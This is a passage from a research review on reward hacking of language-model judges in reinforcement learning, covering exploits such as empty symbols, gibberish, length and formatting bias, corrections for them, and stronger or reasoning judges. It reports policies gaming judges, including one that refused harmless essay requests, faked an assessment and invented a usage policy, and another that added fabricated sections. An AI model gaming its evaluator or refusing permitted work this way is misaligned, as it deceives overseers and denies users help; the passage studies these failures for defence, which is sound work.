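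The same judge failed after about 400 steps on another set of mathematics problems and after about 200 on general science questions. The policy's best score on the science questions was 35.9%, below the 36.4% it had before training, while training with rules alone raised it to 41.4%. A developer who stopped the first experiment at step 400 would have seen nothing wrong. Similarly, a short training run with Zhao and colleagues' fixed judge would not show whether that judge fails later.

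Huang and colleagues present this as a case in which fine-tuning made a judge both more accurate and easier to exploit. But the two versions of the judge had different prompts, which weakens the comparison. Only the fine-tuned version saw the question, and its prompt left out the original's instruction to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings. Either difference could account for some of the extra exploitation, since gibberish was one of the two main exploits and Zhao and colleagues found that showing judges the question made them accept more empty answers.

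The prompts may also explain why the results on model size seem to conflict. In Huang and colleagues' tests, larger chat models generally accepted fewer exploits than smaller ones, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2%. In Zhao and colleagues' main test, the same model accepted about two-thirds of empty answers. But Huang and colleagues didn't show these models the question, and Qwen2.5-72B also did very well on mathematics in Zhao and colleagues' test when it wasn't shown the question.

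### Why accuracy predicts so little

Huang and colleagues also tested their judges with 13 kinds of exploit, including empty symbols, gibberish and claims that the answer is correct. They used four of these judges in training:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Exploits accepted | Result as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1.5-billion-parameter model | 68% | 49% | 12.3% | No exploitation seen |
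| Fine-tuned version | 73% | 62% | 18.8% | Exploited after about 450 steps |
| General-Verifier | 90% | 86% | 7.7% | No exploitation seen |
| xVerify-3B | 90% | 78% | 0.4% | No exploitation seen in 550 steps |

The two most accurate judges accepted fewer exploits than the fine-tuned one, so higher accuracy does not in itself make a judge easier to exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies also exploited the more accurate of two judges less, though still to some extent. But judges with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how many exploits they accept. Qwen2.5-72B, which had a kappa of 0.88 with people, accepted 66.8% of empty answers, while Zhao and colleagues' fixed 7-billion-parameter judge, with a kappa of 0.90, accepted 0.1%.

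Part of the reason is that accuracy counts both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances, but a policy can exploit only the acceptances. Rules that reject 14% of right answers slow learning, but they don't reward a policy for writing "{". A learned judge may make fewer mistakes overall and still be a worse reward if it accepts wrong answers that a policy can produce at will. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the damage in a setting where the true reward of every answer is known. In every repeated run, training against a verifier that erred towards acceptance led to a lower true reward than training on the exact reward, and a second verifier of this kind did more damage.

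xVerify's resistance is harder to explain. It gives its verdict directly, while the other three judges in the table reason first. Huang and colleagues think that reasoning gives an exploit more chances to mislead a judge, as when the "{" became a set. Zhao and colleagues' results support this only in part. They had judges reason five times and take a majority vote. This raised the average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4% but lowered that of Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%. And Qwen2.5-72B's 66.8% came from direct verdicts, so leaving out the reasoning doesn't make a judge safe. xVerify's developers had also fine-tuned it specifically to check answers, which probably helped.

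Luck may have played a part as well. The original 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted 23.6% of empty symbols in the test, yet the policy trained against it never learned to use them. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy wasn't capable enough to find the flaw. Their training runs didn't lead to exploitation of General-Verifier either, but Li and colleagues saw a policy exploit it in theirs.

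## Preferences for length and formatting, and how far they can be corrected

A lone colon is never a correct answer, so developers can label every such answer NO. Preferences for length and formatting are harder to correct, because both often accompany quality. A long answer may include steps or conditions that a short one leaves out, and a list can make instructions easier to follow.

Suppose people find the longer of two answers better 60% of the time, and a judge picks the longer one 75% of the time. A correction that brings the judge down to 50% has gone too far. A good correction would bring it down to 60% and have it pick the longer answer in the cases where that answer is better.

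### Correcting leaderboards for length

Some of the best-known corrections for length were developed for leaderboards such as AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, estimates the probability that the model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. AlpacaEval's developers did not control for length at first, because people in the data they examined also tended to prefer longer answers. But *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) found that model developers could exploit the judge's preference far more than they probably could people's. GPT-4 Turbo's own win rate was 22.9% when its prompt asked for concise answers and 64.3% when it asked for as much detail as possible.

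Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model's answer wins) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ]

The first term is the overall difference in strength between the model m and the baseline b. In the second, d is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens as its input grows, so each increase in length matters less. The third term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, γₓ, which may affect the two models differently.

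The length-controlled win rate is the average win probability over all the instructions when the second term, which accounts for length, is set to zero. For example, suppose the first and third terms add to −0.4 and the length term adds 0.6. The judge prefers the model 55% of the time, but the corrected rate is 40%.

With length control, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and verbose prompts. Length control also raised the win rate of Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about two-thirds as long as the baseline's, from 29.0% to 40.4%. The models that fell furthest in rank were open models trained on human or model preferences, as would be expected if they had learned to exploit the judge's preference for longer answers.

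The correction also brought AlpacaEval's rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arena voters may themselves favor long answers, so closer agreement with them does not prove that the correction removed the right amount of length bias.

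Length control made a new exploit possible. A developer could keep a model's best answers and cut the rest down to a few characters. The regression would attribute the losses to shortness and predict that the model would have won at full length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the model won 3.7% of comparisons but had a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. They then added a penalty on large values of φ, which cut the figure to 12.2% and barely affected ordinary models. Even without the penalty, the exploit would not have helped GPT-4, because versions of it scored 30% or more with their full answers.

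### Correcting human votes for style

Chatbot Arena had a similar problem, although its judges are people. LMSYS, which ran it, already used a Bradley–Terry regression to turn votes into rankings. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) added four features to that regression: the length of each answer and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. It measured each feature as the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

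Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

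These corrections cannot separate the excess preference for length and formatting from the part that reflects quality. As LMSYS points out, step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. The regression may then attribute to length an improvement that came from the reasoning. It estimates how models would rank if style did not count, which is useful for comparing models but does not show how much style should count.

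### A constant answer that still won

Controlling for length also does not correct a judge's other flaws. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant response to every instruction. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the baseline scores 50% by definition. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, two other benchmarks that use language-model judges. These results show that the judge could be badly wrong about an answer even after a length correction that brought the benchmark's rankings closer to people's. Researchers designed the null model to cheat, however, so a policy would not necessarily find the same response in training.

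Leaderboards have since added more controls. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended Chatbot Arena's method to emoji and to how positive or negative an answer sounds. Arena, as the site is now called, cautions that a positive tone may accompany better answers, the same difficulty that arose with length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that controls for length, Markdown formatting and loading time. The third-party tracker LLM Reference reports in *Chatbot Arena* that style control is now Arena's default view.

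### Differences between judges

A correction that works for one judge may be wrong for another. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared five judges on 50 questions, each with a short answer (64 words on average) and a longer rewrite (178 words on average) meant to add no new facts. Each judge's score was the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. A judge that always called a tie would score zero.

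To check whether judges could recognize when extra length was useful, Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length and asked the judges to compare the shortened versions with the originals. In a third test, the judges compared two answers with the same content, one in Markdown and the other in plain prose.

| Judge | Preference for longer answers | Same, with a reasoning and rubric prompt | Picked the complete answer | Preference for Markdown |
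|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% | +0.68 |

Three judges preferred the longer answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones. When the extra length was useful, all five usually recognized the complete answer. Applying the same length penalty to every judge's scores would therefore improve some judges and make others worse.

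The differences between the smaller scores are uncertain. With 50 pairs, Claude's −0.12 means it preferred the shorter answer in six more pairs than the longer one, and GPT-4o's −0.04 is a difference of two pairs. In 16 pairs the rewrite was shorter than the original, so the longer answer was not always the padded one. Soumik ran these tests between April and June 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

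Soumik also tried a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on a rubric, and ran it twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time. This raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%. It also changed Claude's slight preference for shorter answers into a slight preference for longer ones, and raised GPT-4o's length-preference score from −0.04 to +0.28. A change that makes a judge more accurate on average can therefore also reward a policy more for padding its answers.

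Some of the preference for Markdown may be justified. For mathematics questions, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the Markdown version every time, but for creative writing Claude had no preference and Gemini's was weak. Headers and lists probably help readers more with a calculation than with a story. To estimate how much they help, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs themselves. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for every judge except GPT-4o. This suggests most judges favored Markdown too much. But the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so their choices give only a rough target for a correction.

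### Removing a length direction from reward models

The leaderboard corrections adjust verdicts after a judge has made them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the preference for length from inside the judge. A reward model turns a question and answer into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and computes its score from that. They took the difference between the average vector for verbose correct answers to arithmetic problems and the average for concise correct answers. They then scaled this difference to length 1 to get a direction p that roughly represents verbosity.

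They then replaced each answer's vector h with h − (p·h)p, which removes the part of h that points along p. If p pointed along the first coordinate, this would set that coordinate to zero and leave the others unchanged. The reward model needs no retraining.

To test the method, they measured how often five reward models scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. The incorrect answers averaged 184 words. The correct answers came in a concise version of about 171 words and a verbose version of about 477. If length alone does not affect a model's scores, the model should do equally well with both versions.

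| Reward model | Concise correct answers, before → after | Verbose correct answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |

The first four models did worse with verbose answers, so they were penalizing length. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this can overcorrect. Removing the direction recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four models and barely reduced accuracy on concise answers.

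DeBERTa, an older model, has the opposite bias. It initially scored 83.7% on a test in which the verbose answers were correct, because it favored long answers. On concise answers it scored only 49.5%, about the same as guessing. Correcting the bias lowered the 83.7% to 46.6% and revealed that the model had almost no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones on these problems.

The correction did little harm elsewhere. On RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The correlation between DeBERTa's scores and answer length on that test fell from 0.61 to 0.07, but for AllenAI's model it rose from 0.37 to 0.44. AllenAI's model thus penalized long answers to arithmetic problems but tended to score longer answers higher on RewardBench2. We can't tell from the correlation alone whether 0.44 is too high, because the longer answers in RewardBench2 may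 be better.

Fein and colleagues also used the reward models for best-of-64 selection. The correction raised average accuracy on arithmetic from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of that gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by 0.2 points or less. AllenAI's model had improved most in the controlled test, but its accuracy here fell from 71.5% to 71.3%. The correction probably mattered less here because the candidate answers came from one small model and did not include deliberately verbose versions.

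On open-ended AlpacaEval prompts, Fein and colleagues built a new length direction and used a length-controlled judge to compare the answers each reward model chose before and after correction. The answers chosen after correction won more than half the time for four reward models, but 46.2% of the time for AllenAI's, significantly less than half.

This experiment also shows that a correction can succeed on one measure and fail on another. Fein and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that estimates a single relationship between length and score across all prompts. Over all the answers together, the earlier method reduced the average absolute correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and most of the reward models now preferred shorter answers. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant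 measure for best-of-n selection and GRPO training, because both compare answers to the same prompt.

Some biases resisted this kind of correction. Fein and colleagues tried to remove a direction for agreeing with the user. On a general-knowledge test, this reduced how often AllenAI's reward model favored a user's wrong suggestion, from 50% to 36% of the questions it could otherwise answer. But the share of questions on which a user's correct suggestion corrected an error also fell, from 83% to 37%. Removing a single direction could not separate the model's preference for agreement from its use of helpful information. The reward models also showed weak preferences for the writing styles of particular language models, and Fein and colleagues doubt that a simple correction could remove these.

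### A policy that found a formatting style

An accidental case from April 2026 illustrates what formatting can do during training. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) trained four models with each of four reward mixtures, making 16 runs. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO only on questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and GPT-4o judged its answers against the correct ones. GPT-4o also judged the model's answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in training.

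The model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then rose to about 95% over the next few hundred. The model had begun to write longer answers with headers, bullet points, bold text and "Key context" sections, many of which were fabricated.

Su then examined the finished model's answers to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions. GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the answers, well below the peak on the training curve, and Su does not explain the difference. Only 6.7% of all answers contained the reference answer or its main words. (Su's summary gives the 6.7% as a share of the answers judged correct, but the detailed results give it as a share of all answers.) About 85% of the accepted answers did not contain the reference. Five repeated gradings gave nearly the same result each time, so random variation in the judge does not explain these acceptances.

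To test whether formatting was responsible, Su asked GPT-4o to add structure to answers from several models without changing their content, and then judged them again. The share accepted rose from 5.3% to 17.3% for Qwen3-4B before training and from 4.7% to 16.7% for a version trained on a mixture of rewards. When a stronger model did the reformatting, the shares were 20.0% and 22.0%. This suggests that GPT-4o favors structured answers. But formatting may account for only part of the increase, because a model that rewrites an answer may also correct it, and a stronger model would do so more often. Su does not report how many of the reformatted answers contained the reference.

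None of the other 15 runs showed this behavior. Four of them trained only on mathematics with a rule-based reward, so exploiting the judge could not have raised their reward. The other 11 received rewards from the judge on HotpotQA questions, in some cases mixed with other rewards. The reformatting test suggests that the judge would have overrated structured answers from those models too, but they did not converge on that style. Whether a policy exploited this flaw in the judge depended on the model, the reward mixture and probably chance.

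Su replaced the judge's long prompt with a five-line one that asks only whether the two answers are equivalent, and has seen no exploitation in many later runs. This is encouraging but hard to weigh without knowing how many runs there were. If each run with the old prompt had a one-in-12 chance of finding the exploit, there would be about a one-in-three chance that 12 more runs would all miss it. Su also uses the new judge for evaluation, so an exploit that worked on it would raise the test score as well as the reward.

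A fixed test on ordinary answers could easily have missed the original flaw. Before training, GPT-4o accepted 5.3% of Qwen3-4B's SimpleQA answers, fewer than the 8.0% that contained the reference answer, so the judge did not look too lenient. Tests of corrections for length and formatting have the same limit. If a corrected judge does well on a fixed set of answers, that is good evidence that it no longer overrates the corrected feature in similar answers. This may be enough to compare finished models whose developers did not optimize for the judge, but it does not justify using the judge as a reward, because a policy trained under a length penalty may learn to exploit another flaw.

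## Whether stronger judges are exploited less

Corrections for length and formatting each address one known flaw. Developers can also switch to a stronger judge, which should have fewer flaws of every kind. A judge can be stronger because it is larger, grades ordinary answers more accurately, or reasons before giving a score. These traits often occur together, but they don't protect equally well against exploits.

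### Larger reward models and a later decline

The first careful measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of the smaller models and used the large one to measure the true quality of the policy's answers.

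Two formulas describe how true quality rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the true reward R to zero at the start:

Best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly further optimization lowers it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

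In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for reward models of every size, while β shrank smoothly as they grew. Under the formula, true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.5, true reward peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4. If a larger reward model lowers β to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and moves to a KL divergence of 20. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore make much more training worthwhile.

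However, the formula has a peak whenever β is above zero. The true reward falls back to zero at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance, and beyond that the policy is worse than when it started. If the formula holds that far out, a larger reward model only delays the decline.

More training data also helped, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that *Scaling Laws* gives no formula for the effect. Weak evidence suggested that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons were equally robust to best-of-n selection, whatever their size. If this were true of judges in general, developers could choose a judge by testing candidates on a fixed set of answers.

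*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. Correcting for length did not reduce over-optimization in those experiments and may have made it worse.

All of the reward models in the 2022 design, including the large one, were versions of GPT-3. If they shared an error, a policy could exploit it without any visible drop in "true" quality. Gao and colleagues also cautioned that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the trends might not hold for policies that can.

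### Accuracy of the judge, or its lead over the policy

A larger judge might resist exploitation because it makes fewer mistakes, or because it is further ahead of the policy in capability. Policies keep improving, so if resistance depends on that lead, a judge that works today will fail once they catch up.

Wang designed the arithmetic experiments to separate these explanations. Wang trained two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The pair described earlier, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and a 3-billion-parameter judge, was one of 12.

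For each pair, Wang set a threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of the policy's right answers before training, then tracked the share of wrong answers that scored above it. The depth of exploitation is the increase in that share divided by the largest increase possible. For example, if the judge accepts 16% of wrong answers at first and 47% later, the depth is (47 − 16)/(100 − 16), or 0.37. A depth of 1 means the judge accepts every wrong answer.

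Wang measured a judge's accuracy by the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of test problems before training, were:

| Judge | Accuracy before training | Wrong answers accepted, before → steps 101–150 | Depth | Problems solved after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 0.98 | 9% |
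| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 45% → 91% | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 28% → 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 43% → 99% | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 27% → 89% | 0.85 | 21% |

In every family, policies exploited the larger judge less deeply. The larger policy showed the same pattern, with a depth of 0.97 against the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 0.41 against the 7-billion-parameter one. Across all 12 pairs, the rank correlation between accuracy and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The true uncertainty is greater, because the calculation treats the pairs as independent although many share a judge or a policy.

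Size alone predicts depth poorly across model families. Judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85. Accuracy doesn't fully predict depth either, since Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B were almost equally accurate but differed in depth by 0.14.

The better judges mostly limited the damage. The small policy lost the ability to solve most of the problems it could solve before training with the weakest judges, but ended where it began with the best one. No pair's average accuracy rose by more than about four percentage points at any stage. The judges may not be the reason the small policy failed to improve, because training with the answer key didn't clearly help it within 150 steps either.

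To test whether the judge's lead over the policy matters, Wang compared two pairs chosen in advance. In the first, a 3-billion-parameter judge was about six times the size of the small policy. In the second, a 7-billion-parameter judge was about five times the size of the larger policy. Exploitation reached a depth of 0.5 after about 26 steps in the first pair and 90 in the second, though it should have taken at least as long in the first if the lead protected the judge. A second planned comparison pointed the same way. This suggests that the judge's own accuracy mattered more than its lead, but 12 pairs were too few to separate the two effects statistically.

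Only one judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than the policy it graded. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy exploited it to a depth of 0.98, about as quickly as it exploited a judge of its own size. But Qwen3-0.6B solved arithmetic problems nearly as well as the policy, so the result is weak evidence about judges far less capable than the policies they grade.

The exploits were fluent wrong solutions, like the miscounted pictures. Wang took 20 accepted answers from each of 11 pairs and had a language model classify the first error in each answer. The first error was a faulty setup, such as a missing step, in 127 of the 220 answers, an arithmetic slip in 54, and a misreading of the problem in 28. In these pairs, accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than rejected ones, so the policies weren't getting answers accepted by padding them. Wang also found fluent wrong solutions, and no odd strings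 of tokens, against the smaller judge.

Arithmetic slips appeared in 9 of 40 answers that fooled the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 10 of 40 that fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The stronger judge accepted fewer wrong answers, but it seems to have missed the same kinds of error. This weakness is harder to patch than one triggered by a lone "{", because the wrong solutions share no surface feature that a developer could label.

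These experiments were small. Each judge answered yes or no without reasoning, Wang used a single task and prompt, and each pair had only two to four runs. They also covered only general chat models used without further training. Judges trained specifically to check answers don't follow the same pattern, and a judge's training can matter more than its size. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, one of the two related judges was a fine-tuned version of the other. It was more accurate, but policies exploited it more often. The same experiments included xVerify-0.5B, a tiny model fine-tuned to compare answers with a reference. It accepted each of the 14 planted patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and policies failed to exploit it in all six runs.

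### Judges that reason before scoring

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, reports larger experiments on open-ended tasks. They adapted the 2022 design, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge. It scored answers to general instructions from 0 to 9, and they fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges on about 164,000 of those scores. They then trained policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

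Every policy trained against a judge that gave a score immediately learned to exploit it severely, and the policy's scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, as in the 2022 experiments, but the 14-billion-parameter judge was exploited too. A KL penalty didn't prevent this.

Other judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring. They learned first by imitating the reference judge's written reasoning, then through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the reference judge's. Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions earned high scores from both their own judge and the reference judge.

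Tests on a fixed sample of answers would not have predicted this difference. Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge's scores agreed with the reference judge's, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Policy's scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Fell |
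| 4B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the reference judge more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but it was a much worse reward by this measure. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than one point in agreement, yet only the one that had copied the reference judge's reasoning led to high scores. The weak relationship that Gao and colleagues found between error on held-out comparisons and robustness does not hold for these judges.

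Longer reasoning also helped. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges to reason for an average of about 43, about 200 or about 980 tokens. Policies exploited the judge with the shortest reasoning most severely, and those trained against the judge with the longest did best according to the reference judge. Policies trained against the smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached a higher peak than those trained against its non-reasoning counterpart, but they still declined. Reasoning also takes more compute, because the judge must reason about every answer the policy writes. Liu and colleagues gave the reasoning judges as many processors as the policy.

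### An exploit that also fooled the reference judge

Reasoning was a less successful defence than the results so far suggest. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the best policy, Llama-3.1-8B trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, they found that it had stopped helping users. Asked for a short essay on good habits, it refused, made it look as if the response had ended and an assessment had begun, and praised the refusal. It also invented a usage policy that banned what the user had asked for. All 100 outputs they inspected used this strategy.

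The reference judge gave these refusals high scores, so its scores had risen because of an exploit. Performance had improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped, as expected if the policy had found a trick. The judges' prompt already included safeguards against similar tricks from earlier experiments. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times and added rules against the new trick, but the reference judge still failed to detect it.

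The exploit also worked on a different judge in a different kind of test, the Arena-Hard benchmark, in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline's. On the creative-writing part, this policy scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for OpenAI's o3. On the harder, more general prompts, it scored 39.1%. Policies that started from the other two models scored lower.

This exploit is arguably easy to notice and therefore fixable. Anyone who read ten of the outputs would notice that the model refuses to write essays. Developers could use a separate classifier to count refusals of harmless requests, or give such refusals a reward of zero. Prompt rules failed, but a filter that runs before the judge doesn't depend on the judge's ability to detect the exploit.

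A filter would stop this exploit, but the policy might find another. Although Liu and colleagues did not retrain with such a filter, another of their experiments suggests what could happen. They trained a policy against a reasoning judge that compared two answers instead of scoring one. This policy learned to supplement the user's request with requirements its own answer already met, making the competing answer seem to fall short. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. A filter for refusals wouldn't have caught this exploit, but a person reading the answers probably would have.

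On a more pessimistic reading, better judges select for exploits that transfer. A policy can fool a judge that has crude flaws with a trick that works on that judge alone. If a better judge rejects such tricks, the policy can succeed only with ones that are harder to detect, and those are more likely to fool other judges too.

Wang's experiments offer some support for this. Wang had Llama-3.2-3B score wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Exploits learned against the 1.5-billion-parameter judge hardly worked on Llama, with a depth of 0.05 for one policy and −0.18 for the other. A negative depth means that Llama accepted fewer of them than of the policy's wrong answers from before training. For exploits learned against the 3- and 7-billion-parameter judges, the depth was between 0.07 and 0.36. But some of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter runs were actually correct, so those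 figures may overstate the transfer.

Liu and colleagues' results support the pessimistic reading less than they seem to. The exploits that fooled the reference judge came from using judges that had copied its reasoning. When reasoning judges had learned from its scores alone, the reference judge caught the resulting exploits. The exploit may therefore have transferred because the smaller judges had picked up the reference judge's weaknesses, rather than because they were strong. GPT-4.1 is a separate model, but it may share some of gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses because OpenAI made both. Testing the exploit on judges from several other developers would be more informative.

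Both explanations cast doubt on using a stronger judge to measure true quality. This method works only while the reference judge can detect whatever exploits the policy has learned. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall because their large reward model gave the outputs lower scores. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the most severe failure produced some of the best scores, and only reading the outputs revealed it.

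### A judge weaker than the policy

Developers who train the most capable models may have no stronger judge to use. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied this case at Google DeepMind. A model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

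When the judge saw only the policy's solutions, the scores it gave rose while the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. An even weaker judge failed sooner. These results agree with the trends in the other experiments, but they do not show whether a judge's accuracy or its lead over the policy protects it from exploitation, because weakening the judge reduces both.

Kenton and colleagues then trained the model that wrote the solutions to also act as a critic, which argued against them and earned a reward whenever the judge rejected one. The judge read both sides, and its verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up for many more training steps. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so adding the critic made up about 45% of the difference between that result and training without a critic. With an even weaker judge, adding a round in which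 the solver replied to the critic compensated for the judge's weakness.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments, its arguments grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge favored longer arguments. Limiting the critic to 150 words fixed this but made its arguments less clear when an error took longer to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

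Slower training may explain some of the stability and part of the delay before any decline. Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the learning rate for the debates, and only half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems, so each step probably applied less optimization pressure to the solutions.

### Retraining the judge and training against it again

Developers can also strengthen a judge through adversarial training, which means training it on examples designed to fool it. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tried this on reward models in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They edited bad responses until the reward model scored them above good ones, making up to 512 small edits in a row and choosing the best edit a search could find at each step. They then trained new reward models to resist several kinds of attack at once.

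| Attack on a bad response | Succeeded before | Succeeded after | Average edits needed, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, and deleted or repeated words | 93% | 63% | 98 → 276 |
| Token swaps chosen using the model's parameters | 95% | 65% | 94 → 272 |
| Natural-looking word swaps | 99% | 97% | 49 → 83 |

The attacks became more difficult, but most still worked. Protection against one kind of attack didn't always extend to others. For example, training against typos or token swaps did not reliably help against irrelevant sentences inserted into a response. Natural-looking word swaps remained the most effective attack and are probably the closest of the three to what a policy would write.

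These were deliberate attacks with a large budget, and a policy in training may never find such edits, so Tamber and colleagues also trained new policies against the original and hardened reward models. Gemini 3 Flash compared the trained policies' answers. It preferred those from policies trained against hardened models in about 46% of comparisons and those from the policy trained against the original model in 39% to 43%, and the rest were ties. The difference was small but statistically significant, and the policies trained against hardened models tended to stay closer to their starting point. Hardening therefore seems to have held up when new policies were trained, and to have helped a little. But Gemini is also a language-model judge, so an exploit that fooled it too would have counted as an improvement.

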